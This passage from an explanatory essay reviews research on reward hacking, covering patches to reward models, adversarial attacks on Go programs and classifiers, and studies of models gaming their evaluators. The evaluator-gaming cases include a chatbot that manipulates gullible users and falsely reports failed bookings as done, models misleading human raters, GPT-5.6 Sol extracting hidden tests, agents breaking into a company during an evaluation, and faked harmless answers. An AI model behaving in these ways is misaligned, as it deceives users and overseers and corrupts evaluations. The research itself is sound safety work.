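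Shang and colleagues also conclude from the formula that some evaluator mistakes make training faster. Suppose a policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones the rest of the time, and their true values are 1, 0.8 and −1. With a perfect evaluator, the average score is −0.44. The mediocre answer's logit grows at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast as the best answer's, which grows at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and then it learns very slowly because the average score is close to that answer's score.

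Now suppose the evaluator wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average falls to −0.98, the mediocre answer's logit starts to shrink, and the best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.0198, so the policy moves directly toward the best answer. The researchers prove that if the best answer is rare enough at the start, the policy can take longer to improve with the perfect evaluator than with the mistaken one, by any amount of time.

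In best-of-n, the same mistake is purely harmful. A sample of ten lacks the best answer about 90% of the time, and the evaluator then cannot tell the mediocre answer from the bad ones.

Other mistakes make almost no difference to reinforcement learning. An answer that scores below the policy's average usually loses probability even if its exact score is wrong. An overrated answer that the policy almost never gives also has little effect, because its probability grows at a rate proportional to its current value.

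The guarantee in this second result holds only if overrated answers are rare enough at the start of training, and the starting probability it permits shrinks exponentially with training time. In a real network, answers also share features, so an overrated answer can become more common because it resembles answers that deserve their high scores.

Similar problems can arise with automatic checks. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, the model could end up learning only that one with the half-point reward, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.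 In other cases the half-point reward succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so neither is safer in general.

### Thirteen reward models and four policies

To test their theory on ordinary chat prompts, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. A separate reward model served as the gold standard. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that does not count a wrong ranking as an error when all the inferior answers score below the policy's average, since such answers are unlikely to become more common.

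The forgiving version of accuracy usually predicted the improvement in gold score better. But no version had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the improvement, and some correlations were negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor than accuracy on examples from the prompts used in training.

With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation can easily be off by 0.3 in either direction by chance, so the individual figures mean little. The overall pattern is more convincing because it was similar with another set of prompts, another gold model and a GPT model as the judge. That pattern gives little support for proportional returns to accuracy in reinforcement learning, at least for small policies and the range of ready-made reward models a developer might find.

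These correlations are lower than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found, probably in part because the 13 reward models differed in many ways. The ten in Wen and colleagues' experiment had the same starting model and training data, so their accuracy varied for a single reason. Cleaning up the labels for an existing reward model is more like that experiment, while picking a reward model from a leaderboard is more like comparing the 13. Even a developer who cleans up the labels may gain nothing if the policy has already reached a plateau like the one Malik and colleagues observed.

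These experiments varied model size, data, label noise or the choice of reward model, each of which can change both the ordinary errors and the flaws, and none of them counted the flaws. A reward model that gains five points of accuracy may have lost half its flaws or none. This could explain why accuracy predicts so much less once the optimizer can reach the flaws, but researchers would have to remove known flaws and optimize against the evaluator again to test this.

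## What happened when researchers fixed flaws and optimized again?

To learn how much a patch helps, a developer has to let a policy exploit an evaluator, fix the flaws it used, and then train a new policy against the repaired evaluator. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this with a reward model for clinical counseling. The new policy exploited other flaws, and the quality of its replies fell again.

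### Retraining on known flaws

The policy, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, wrote a counselor's next reply in a conversation with a patient. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The researchers estimated true value with MindEval, a separate benchmark in which an AI judge scores mental health conversations. When they trained the policy on the reward model alone, its score from the reward model kept rising, but its MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of the 200 training steps.

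In another run, a language model read samples of the policy's replies during training and described 20 habits that the reward model seemed to overrate. Many of these habits are harmless in a single reply. For example, a counselor can reasonably open with a filler word, but the policy trained on the reward model alone came to open about 60% of its replies with the same one.

The researchers then built about 15,000 new training pairs from the policy's own replies. The preferred reply in each pair had none of the listed habits, and the rejected reply had at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 samples the reward model had originally learned from, so about a third of the new training set targeted known flaws. Accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so by that measure alone the new data had almost no effect.

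The new data changed which flaws the policy exploited. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy against the new reward model, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while its proxy score kept climbing. They report that the policy picked up mostly different habits this time.

A second decline with mostly new flaws fits a reward model with many flaws better than one with few. Suppose the first run found 20 flaws, which were then repaired. If the reward model had 22 flaws and training finds each with a probability of 90%, two would remain for the next run to find. If it had 200 flaws and training finds each with a probability of 10%, 180 would remain, and the next run would find about 18.

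But retraining may also have created some of the new flaws. A reward model that learns to penalize one habit could start to overrate its opposite. The researchers could also have added to the problem by requiring each preferred reply to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. Any flaw missing from the list would have been more common among these replies than among ordinary ones, so retraining would have reinforced it. Scoring the new policy's replies with the old reward model would help to separate older flaws from those that retraining introduced.

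The researchers ran this test on only one task, and the reward model is proprietary, so others can't easily repeat it.

The researchers also trained a policy on longer conversations against the unrepaired reward model. It picked up some of the same habits as the first policy. Some flaws therefore seem to turn up reliably, and patching those should help more than patching flaws at random.

### Patching while the policy trains

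Baldo and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward during training. Every five steps, their method, Dynalize, has a language model read 32 recent answers with their scores and propose at most one new penalty. A smaller model checks every answer against the active penalties, and each penalty that applies lowers the answer's reward by 0.5. A penalty lapses after a step in which no answer triggers it.

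They tried Dynalize on counseling and on short stories, with a different reward model and benchmark for each.

| | Counseling, best | Counseling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak score in both tasks and made the later decline about 60% smaller. The winner's curse probably inflated all the peaks a little, because the researchers picked each best checkpoint by its score. The final scores are therefore the safer comparison.

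Patching during training probably works better than a one-time repair because it targets whatever the policy is exploiting at that moment. The counting model assumes that one flaw is enough to spoil a run, but with Dynalize a flaw does damage only until it is penalized. The filler word spread at first as it had without penalties, then declined after a penalty for it took effect. But the method can't act until a habit shows up in the policy's answers, and common habits never disappeared completely. At the end of training, the average counseling reply still showed between one and two of the listed habits, compared with more than four when the policy trained on the reward model alone.

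The language model that wrote the penalties for counseling also judged the MindEval conversations, which could have favored Dynalize. But with a different judge, the final advantage was slightly larger, at 4.06 against 3.54.

### More loopholes, smaller payoffs

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested a longer series of patches in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated systems of rules in which a policy writes plans and a language model works out what each plan would achieve and scores it. For 32 of the systems, they took real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed, and removed the fixes. They never instructed the policy to look for loopholes. After each round of training, they wrote a rule against every successful exploit and showed it to the policy. A plan that broke any of these rules received no reward.

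In runs of about ten rounds, the policy rediscovered loopholes that matched 61% of the historical fixes. Security researchers also disagree about whether defenders find the same flaws as attackers. This result suggests that regulators and a trained policy find a fair number of the same loopholes, though the language model may have read about these regulations and their loopholes, which would increase the overlap.

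The researchers extended five of the simulations to 100 rounds.

| Simulated rules | Loopholes found | Round with the best score | Outputs that obeyed every rule in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Government procurement | 46 | 50 | 0% |

New loopholes kept accumulating through all 100 rounds, but the highest scores came before the end. Liu, Mou and colleagues say four of the five systems peaked early, but by their own figures only three did. The other two peaked later, the salary cap at round 36 and procurement at round 50.

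Whether patching worked here depends on whether one counts all the remaining loopholes or only those that score higher than an honest plan. The second count is the one that matters, because optimization won't steer the policy toward a loophole that scores lower.

Even that number doesn't measure how much harm each loophole does. SocioHack reports proxy scores, which show that later loopholes yielded lower scores, but not that they did less damage. A benchmark like MindEval tests harm more directly, because a policy that exploits many trivial flaws can still do well on it. By that test, the flaws left in the retrained counseling reward model were serious enough to matter.

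The number of distinct loopholes in SocioHack is uncertain, because some of those in the table may be variants of others. Many of the patches banned an exploit's wording but not its mechanism. The policy could read each new rule, and in the credit card and drug patent simulations it changed its wording to fit the rules while keeping the same basic scheme.

A low share of permitted outputs is also hard to interpret. In four of the five systems, every output in the last round broke at least one accumulated rule or was malformed. That could mean the patches had closed all the loopholes the policy was using, but rules that reject every output may also reject honest plans.

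### Hardening the evaluator before training

Other researchers have tried to make evaluators robust before the policy starts to exploit them. The simplest approach is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues review early work on ensembles, including 2023 studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, and conclude that ensembles can slow reward hacking but don't prevent it.

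The researchers' own method trains an attacker to find a reward model's flaws. The attacker earns a reward for answers that the target reward model scores high and a second reward model scores low. It succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the overrated answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

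The researchers added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as rejected examples, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. They report that policies could then train for three times as many steps as usual without reward hacking.

This is a fairly demanding test, since the repaired reward model was put through both a renewed attack and ordinary reinforcement learning. But the attack relies on disagreement between two reward models. If both overrate a confident tone, the attack won't expose that flaw, and retraining won't correct it. The attack's failure after two rounds therefore shows only that it could find no more flaws on which the two models disagree.

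*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several defenses. In the paper's own method, a model called the Hacker searches for answers that a fixed reward model overrates, while a classifier called the Auditor learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker also earns more for answers that the Auditor misses. When a new policy later trains on the reward model, the Auditor reduces the reward for any answer it flags.

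The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing the visible tests without solving the problem. Answer length is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| | Sycophancy | Answer length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
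| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Reinforcement learning on the original reward model raised the rate of code gaming by about 53 percentage points. The ensemble prevented 31% of that increase, retraining on the Hacker's exploits prevented 46%, and the Auditor prevented 73%. For sycophancy, they prevented 53%, 73% and 93% of the increase, respectively.

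Retraining looks much more effective here than it did for Baldo and colleagues, even though both groups trained new policies against the repaired reward models. But the groups measured different things. Beigi and colleagues counted only the three kinds of exploit they set out to reduce, so a policy that switched to a fourth kind would appear to have stopped exploiting the reward model. Retraining improved overall quality much less. On the coding task, GPT-4o preferred the policy's answers to the original model's 56.8% of the time with the unrepaired reward model, 58.4% with the retrained one, and 64.6% with the Auditor.

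The Auditor faced a new optimizer in these ordinary training runs, because the policy had to get past it to earn a full reward. Training a new Hacker specifically to defeat the finished Auditor would be a harder test.

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested their repair only on known flaws. A typical reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of its internal features. HARVE compares good answers with overrated ones to find the combinations of features that lead the reward model to overrate answers, and removes those combinations from the weights. This takes a small set of examples and no retraining.

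The researchers tried repairing flaws in eight reward models, using pairs of good and flawed answers that covered 13 kinds of flaw. For each model, they targeted the three or four kinds it handled worst among those in professional fields such as law. On average, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the good answer rose from 62% to 86% for the targeted kinds, but only from 80% to 81% for the others. (The paper gives the average gain on targeted flaws as 21.1 points, but its detailed results work out to about 24.) Three of the eight models got slightly worse on the other kinds.

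The edits also raised accuracy on a separate benchmark of difficult comparisons by an average of about five points, though a single reward model accounted for half of the total gain. Liu, Bo and colleagues didn't train any policies against the edited reward models, so the experiment can't show whether an optimizer would exploit other flaws instead.

### New opponents for a Go program

Go is a cleaner test because anyone can see who won. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human, yet researchers found that a trained opponent could beat it with a strategy that is weak against everyone else. The opponent exploits KataGo's tendency to misjudge groups of stones that form a loop. It won 97% of games against a 2022 version with no defense against this strategy.

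Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether defenses against this attack would hold up against newly trained opponents. Each opponent trained by playing many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, much as a policy trains against a fixed reward model.

KataGo's developer had added positions from the known attack to the program's training games. The researchers tried a more systematic defense, alternately training KataGo and an opponent against each other for nine rounds.

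| Defense | Known attacks win | New opponent wins | New opponent's training compute, relative to the defended program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Training on attack positions | 0% | 91%, with a new kind of attack | 6% |
| Nine rounds against an opponent | A few percent | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds against an opponent | A few percent | 81% | under 5% |

If researchers had tested only against known attacks, both defenses would have seemed to nearly solve the problem. The opponent in the 81% result started from an early form of the original attack and never faced any of the program's intermediate versions, yet it still learned to beat the final one.

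The defenses made the program harder to beat, and the later attacks seemed to work in a narrower range of situations. When the defended program searched much longer before each move, the opponent from the ninth round won only 42% of games. After the developer added the newly discovered attacks to KataGo's training, Tseng and colleagues trained another opponent, which won 56% of games against a long-searching version from May 2024.

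Nearly all the reliable attacks were variations on the original loop. A person who understands the trick can defend against every version of it, but KataGo apparently learned to handle particular shapes rather than the general idea. To test whether the type of neural network caused the weakness, the researchers also built a Go program with a different type, a vision transformer, but loop attacks beat it too.

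### The cost of attack and defense

An attack that needs a twentieth as much compute as the defense is a bad sign for the defender, but the ratio could change as both sides use more. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit behind the Go study, has examined this with small language models that perform tasks such as filtering spam. The attacker adds a few tokens to a message to make the model misclassify it. An attacker can search again after someone fixes a deployed filter, so these experiments resemble repeated patching of an evaluator.

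In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a 2024 post, FAR.AI attacked its models of 7 million to 1 billion parameters, added 200 of the attacked examples to the training data, retrained the models and repeated the process. On movie reviews, the test used the same type of attack as training but let it run three times as long. This attack succeeded against the larger models about half the time after three rounds of retraining and less than 20% of the time after ten. Against the smaller models, it still succeeded about half the time after ten rounds.

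Larger models also generalized better between attacks. When FAR.AI trained models only on attacks that added random tokens, the larger ones became more resistant to a stronger attack that uses the model's gradients to choose the tokens, while the smaller ones gained little. This is one of the clearer cases where fixing some errors also prevents others that the developer hasn't seen.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), also from FAR.AI, stresses that an experiment with a fixed amount of attack compute allows only limited conclusions, because both attackers and defenders can use more compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) cites this research among its evidence that attacks improve predictably with compute and that increasing a model's size doesn't by itself consistently make it more robust in standard tests.

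*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses FAR.AI's spam data to estimate how much compute a defender needs to limit a gradient attack with 128 search steps to a 10% success rate, while keeping the model about as accurate on ordinary messages. The estimate includes the compute used to search for attacked examples. Larger models needed less defense compute relative to their original training compute.

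But models trained only on random-token attacks did not reach the target at any size. Larger models did gain some protection in the earlier result, but that test used a much shorter gradient attack and a looser standard of success. Fixing the flaws that a weak search finds can therefore help against a stronger search and still leave far too many errors for a developer who needs the attack to fail nine times out of ten.

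### Where patches generalized

The counting model predicts that when an optimizer can find many flaws, the first patches change little and most of the benefit comes from the last ones. The retrained counseling reward model and the Go programs fit the prediction about early patches. In both cases, the repairs worked against known exploits, but a modest amount of new training was enough to find others.

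The spam and movie review models, by contrast, became more resistant within a few rounds, long before the attacker ran out of successful attacks. Each round evidently fixed many errors at once. That is easier when every attack has the same form, such as a few strange tokens at the end of a message, because the model can learn to ignore the ending. A policy trained against a reward model can vary its answers in far more ways.

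Beigi and colleagues found a similar effect across different kinds of exploit. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut average answer length from 347 to 178 tokens, nearly as much as one trained on length, which cut it to 162. The sycophancy Auditor lowered code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code gaming lowered it to 19.6%. Sycophancy and long-windedness seem to have a common cause inside the reward model, which code gaming mostly does not share.

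Shared causes can also help the optimizer. When a Hacker was trained only on code gaming, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in its training rewarded sycophancy.

The Go results show that patching some attacks doesn't always protect a system against others with the same cause. The loop attacks share a cause, and KataGo trained on a great many examples of them, but the fixes still didn't carry over from one shape to the next. The system also has to learn the cause from the examples, and the movie review results suggest that larger models are better at this.

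The value of early patches also depends on whether the developer can tell when quality starts to fall and stop training there. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 flaws, and each has a 1% chance of turning up during a 200-step run. The first flaw will turn up after about 20 steps on average. Patching half the flaws doubles that to 40 steps, and patching 90% extends it to 200. If the developer always trains for 200 steps, the first 500 patches barely help, because 99.3% of runs still hit a flaw. But a developer who stops when quality starts to fall gets twice as much useful training from the same patches.

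Bukharin and colleagues report a threefold increase in the time before reward hacking. If training finds flaws at a constant rate, this would be equivalent to removing about two thirds of the flaws that training can find. Removing the same share might show no benefit in a fixed-length run with hundreds of flaws.

The second half of the counting model's prediction, that returns grow sharply once few flaws are left, is harder to test because nobody knew how many flaws these reward models had in total. A repair might have removed 10% of them or 90%. An experimenter could test it by planting a known number of flaws in an otherwise reliable evaluator, patching them in stages and training a new policy after each stage.

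## Do today's AI systems seek out flaws in how they are scored?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, and warned that their scaling laws might break down for models capable of it. Researchers have since trained a model that treats users differently depending on how easily they are pleased, and have caught another trying to extract the hidden tests that decided its score. It is less clear how much of this behavior comes from a policy that models its evaluator, and how much from drift toward whatever training happened to reward.

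### Learning which users to exploit

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist, and in another it tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. The original model behaved well almost all the time, and new behavior arose during training only through random sampling. But within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users to take drugs and telling others that failed bookings had gone through.

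The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic, so that only 2% of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Given two conversations that differed only in the description of the user's character, it gave harmful advice to the gullible user and sound advice to the independent one. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

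Average error would barely reveal such a flaw. Suppose 2% of users rate harmful encouragement one point too high and all other ratings are correct. Even if a policy encourages everyone, the average error in its ratings is only 0.02. That policy would lose the approval of the other 98%, but a policy that can tell the two groups apart gains from the 2% without losing the approval of the others. The policy can't choose its users, which limits the damage. If a flaw worked on every prompt, though, the policy could exploit it in all of its answers.

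Reinforcement alone can explain the targeting, even though it looks deliberate. Each thumbs-up from a gullible user makes encouragement more likely in similar conversations. The model's written reasoning doesn't establish whether the targeting was deliberate. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, but such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

The experiment included no real users. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real people would rate answers this way. They also note that a policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will score it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

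### Raters who became less accurate

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice, and the other was to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

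| Task and training reward | Rater errors before | Rater errors after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the raters' approval rate by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but hardly changed the share of outputs that were correct. The raters tried at least as hard as before, and spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model. In the first row, the raters did worse than a coin toss after training, which random misreading alone would be unlikely to produce.

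The programs show how an exploit can carry over from one evaluator to another. Training rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The raters wrote their own tests, which the model never saw, but these were usually simple too, and some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all of the raters' tests. When the researchers rewarded a model for true correctness, its wrong outputs misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

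A follow-up by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputes much of this. They found that the training code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to about 480. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward model was given none of the story. Because the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't check its answers, the policy could raise its score only by sounding more convincing.

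Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, using complete stories, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. The reward still rose, but now accuracy rose with it, from 49% to 72%. They conclude that the missing text fully explains the original reward hacking, but the change of model or the added reasoning must explain part of the difference. In their own check, which kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose.

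They tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with roughly 30% of the problem descriptions cut short, so its result is more reliable than the other two. The corrected experiment also suggests that a policy is more likely to exploit an evaluator when honest work can't raise its score, a condition the flaw-counting model leaves out.

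### A model that looks for the hidden tests

More recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

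| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Under its usual rule, the top of the confidence interval is eight times the bottom, but counting cheating as success multiplies the estimate by about 24 or more. Running more tasks would narrow the interval but would not settle whether cheating should count as success.

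In both examples, the model collected information about the scoring during the task, which blind sampling and drift don't require. This behavior fits an optimizer that models its evaluator, whatever training produced it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) likewise judged that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

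These findings show that some current systems look for flaws in an evaluator without being told to, but they don't establish how often this happens in ordinary use. METR notes that the prompts and exact task wording can affect the cheating rate. Both cases also come from evaluations, where exploiting a flaw affects the measured score. The same behavior during training could also affect what the model learns.

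### Higher scores without intent

Test suites that accept wrong solutions can inflate scores even if no model looks for their flaws. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for solutions that would pass each task's tests without fixing the bug, then ran them and a reference solution to compare their behavior. In the first of three runs, the tests for 28 of the 49 tasks accepted a solution that behaved differently from the reference.

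Rajan then looked up how 134 publicly submitted AI systems had done on the same tasks. On average they passed 63.5% of the 28 leaky tasks and 25.7% of the others. Among tasks that people had rated as equally difficult, the difference was 28.6 percentage points, and 130 of the 134 systems did better on the leaky ones.

Honest mistakes could cause a gap of this size. Suppose a model fixes 40% of bugs properly and writes an incomplete fix for another 30%. Strict tests pass 40% of its solutions, while leaky tests that accept the incomplete fixes pass 70%. The leaky tests add 30 points to its score for the same work. To show intent, evidence would have to show that the model wrote something because of the tests.

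Even the inflation is probably much smaller than 28.6 points. Sonnet 5.5 could expose a task as leaky only by writing something that passed, so the leaky group contains few tasks that are hard to pass. It found a passing solution of some kind for 32 tasks, including all 28 leaky ones, and the gap for those 32 was nearly as large, at 27.1 points. When Rajan picked random tasks of matched difficulty that Sonnet 5.5 could also pass, the gap was at least as large 9% of the time. Counting only the tasks that proved leaky in at least two of the three runs lowered this figure to 1.4%. Leaky tests therefore seem to raise scores somewhat, but most of the gap reflects how easy the tasks are to pass.

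Individual solutions are better evidence of intent. Rajan checked 873 solutions from the training data of an open coding model that had passed their tests. On a case described in the bug report, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the total to be wrong fixes. Some of these could be ordinary mistakes, but a model is unlikely to have written two of the solutions by accident. One skipped the exact position in a nested data structure that the test checked, and the other recognized the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table the model had written.

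How often this happens depends heavily on the standard for confirming an error. Of 1,344 passing solutions from five leading models on a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. AI reviewers made all of Rajan's judgments about these solutions, and no person checked them. Rajan also cites TestJack, an audit that rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, with different models and a different rule for confirming errors.

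### Tests that separate noise from search

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that researchers can't tell which kind of Goodhart effect is at work from symptoms alone and need evidence about the mechanism. Four tests can provide some of that evidence, because noise, drift and an optimizer that models its evaluator should give different results.

| Test | Blind sampling with normal noise | Drift during training | Optimizer that models its evaluator |
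|---|---|---|---|
| Does true value fall as the score rises? | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Do new exploits replace patched ones? | Hardly | Yes, after retraining | Yes, perhaps immediately |
| Does behavior change when the model learns how scoring works? | No | Only if training rewarded responses to similar cues | Yes |
| Does exploitation grow with capability? | No | Possibly | Probably |

A fall in true value rules out normally distributed noise, but it doesn't prove that the optimizer sought out flaws, because heavy-tailed errors can cause the same fall in best-of-n. True value eventually fell in experiments by Gao and colleagues, stayed about level in those by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, and rose in those by Chandna and colleagues once they gave the models complete stories. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to above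 80%, but it also made empty rhetoric, weasel words and two other kinds of misleading language more common. Honesty got worse, though the responses may have improved in other ways.

Exploitable flaws don't always do measurable harm. Rajan's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested whether training against checks that accept some wrong programs makes a model worse, and found a difference of only 0.20 points on new problems. However, an average can hide harm that affects few people, such as the 2% of users in the therapy experiment.

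The second test is to patch a flaw and see whether other exploits become more common. Suppose two flaws each turn up in 1% of best-of-n samples, and the first scores higher. Patching the first raises how often the second wins only from 0.99% to 1%. If a policy switches most of its answers from one exploit to another, something is steering it toward exploits.

Williams and colleagues saw such a switch when they used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking at all. The retrained counseling reward model led to a similar change in behavior. Drift can explain both cases, because further training gave each policy time to find the new exploit.

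This test works only if the patch removes the exploit, because otherwise the policy can keep using it without having to search for another. Rajan had a language model write additional tests for eight leaky tasks. An AI judge concluded that seven were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

Researchers can distinguish drift from an optimizer that models its evaluator by giving the same model the same task and changing only what it knows about the scoring. The paired conversations in the therapy experiment come close to this test, because the user is the evaluator. The description of the user did change the model's behavior, but training had rewarded the model for responding to such descriptions. Rajan instructed Sonnet 5.5 to cheat on 129 tasks from two recent versions of the Terminal-Bench benchmark, and it succeeded on three, each time only after reading the grading code.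 This shows that information about the scoring helps a model that has been told to cheat, but it doesn't show that a model would use the information unprompted.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model they had trained to exploit known biases of reward models while hiding that it does so. Because they trained it to behave this way, it is more useful for testing detection methods than for estimating how often the behavior arises naturally. A method that detects flaws in a deliberately trained model may also fail on other models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried a method that reads a model's internal activations. It worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on their own misleading model.

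GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to uncover hidden tests are the best evidence that a current model will use information about its scoring without being told to. A cleaner experiment would give a model a false description of the scorer. A policy that models its evaluator would switch to whatever should score well under that description, while one that had only drifted would keep its old habits.

Recent evidence suggests that more capable models may exploit scoring flaws more, whereas in 2022 Gao and colleagues found that a policy exploited the reward model no more than one a fifth its size. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 got wrong solutions accepted on 22.4% of Rajan's 49 tasks, and the newer Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Both models had instructions to look for flaws. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied models that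 answer dangerous requests with harmless fakes. Among four Qwen3 models that reason before answering, the larger ones seemed to fake more often, but four models are too few to establish a trend. METR's record cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is also consistent with more capable models cheating more, though that model differs from earlier ones in its training as well as its ability.

More capable models are also better at honest work, which can make exploiting the evaluator less worthwhile. That may partly explain why Chandna and colleagues saw no reward hacking with a newer model, even when they cut the stories short. Greater capability could also make cheating harder to detect. METR warns that if future models show far fewer signs of misbehavior, they may have learned to evade monitoring, so a falling rate of detected cheating wouldn't by itself show that models had stopped looking for flaws.

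## Where should money for reward models, raters and judges go?

Suppose the chatbot company can pay either for more ratings, which reduce random noise, or for people to find and patch its evaluator's flaws. The better choice depends mostly on how many flaws the evaluator has and how likely the policy is to exploit them.

### One budget, two purchases

The numbers in this example are invented. The drafts' true values have a standard deviation of 1, the evaluator's noise variance is 0.5, and the company keeps the highest-scoring of 100 drafts. For the same price, option A halves the noise variance and option B patches flaws. By the normal-noise formula, option A raises the winning draft's value from 2.508/√1.5 = 2.047 to 2.508/√1.25 = 2.243, and option B leaves it unchanged.

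Let φ be the chance that the evaluator faces an optimizer that seeks flaws, whether through drift in training or because it models its evaluator. As in the counting model, such an optimizer finds each flaw with probability p = 1%, and a single exploited flaw makes the run worthless. If h is the chance that it finds at least one flaw and V is the value of an unexploited run, the expected true value is

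V × (1 − φh).

Suppose first that the evaluator has 100 flaws and B removes 90 of them. Then h is 63.4% under A and 9.6% under B, and the two options are equally good when

2.243 × (1 − 0.634φ) = 2.047 × (1 − 0.096φ).

Solving for φ gives 0.1954/1.2261, or about 16%. B is the better purchase above that and A below it.

Now suppose the evaluator has 1,000 flaws and B removes half. Under A, h is 99.996%, and under B it is still 99.3%. The same calculation gives 0.1954/0.2088, so B is better only if φ is above about 94%.

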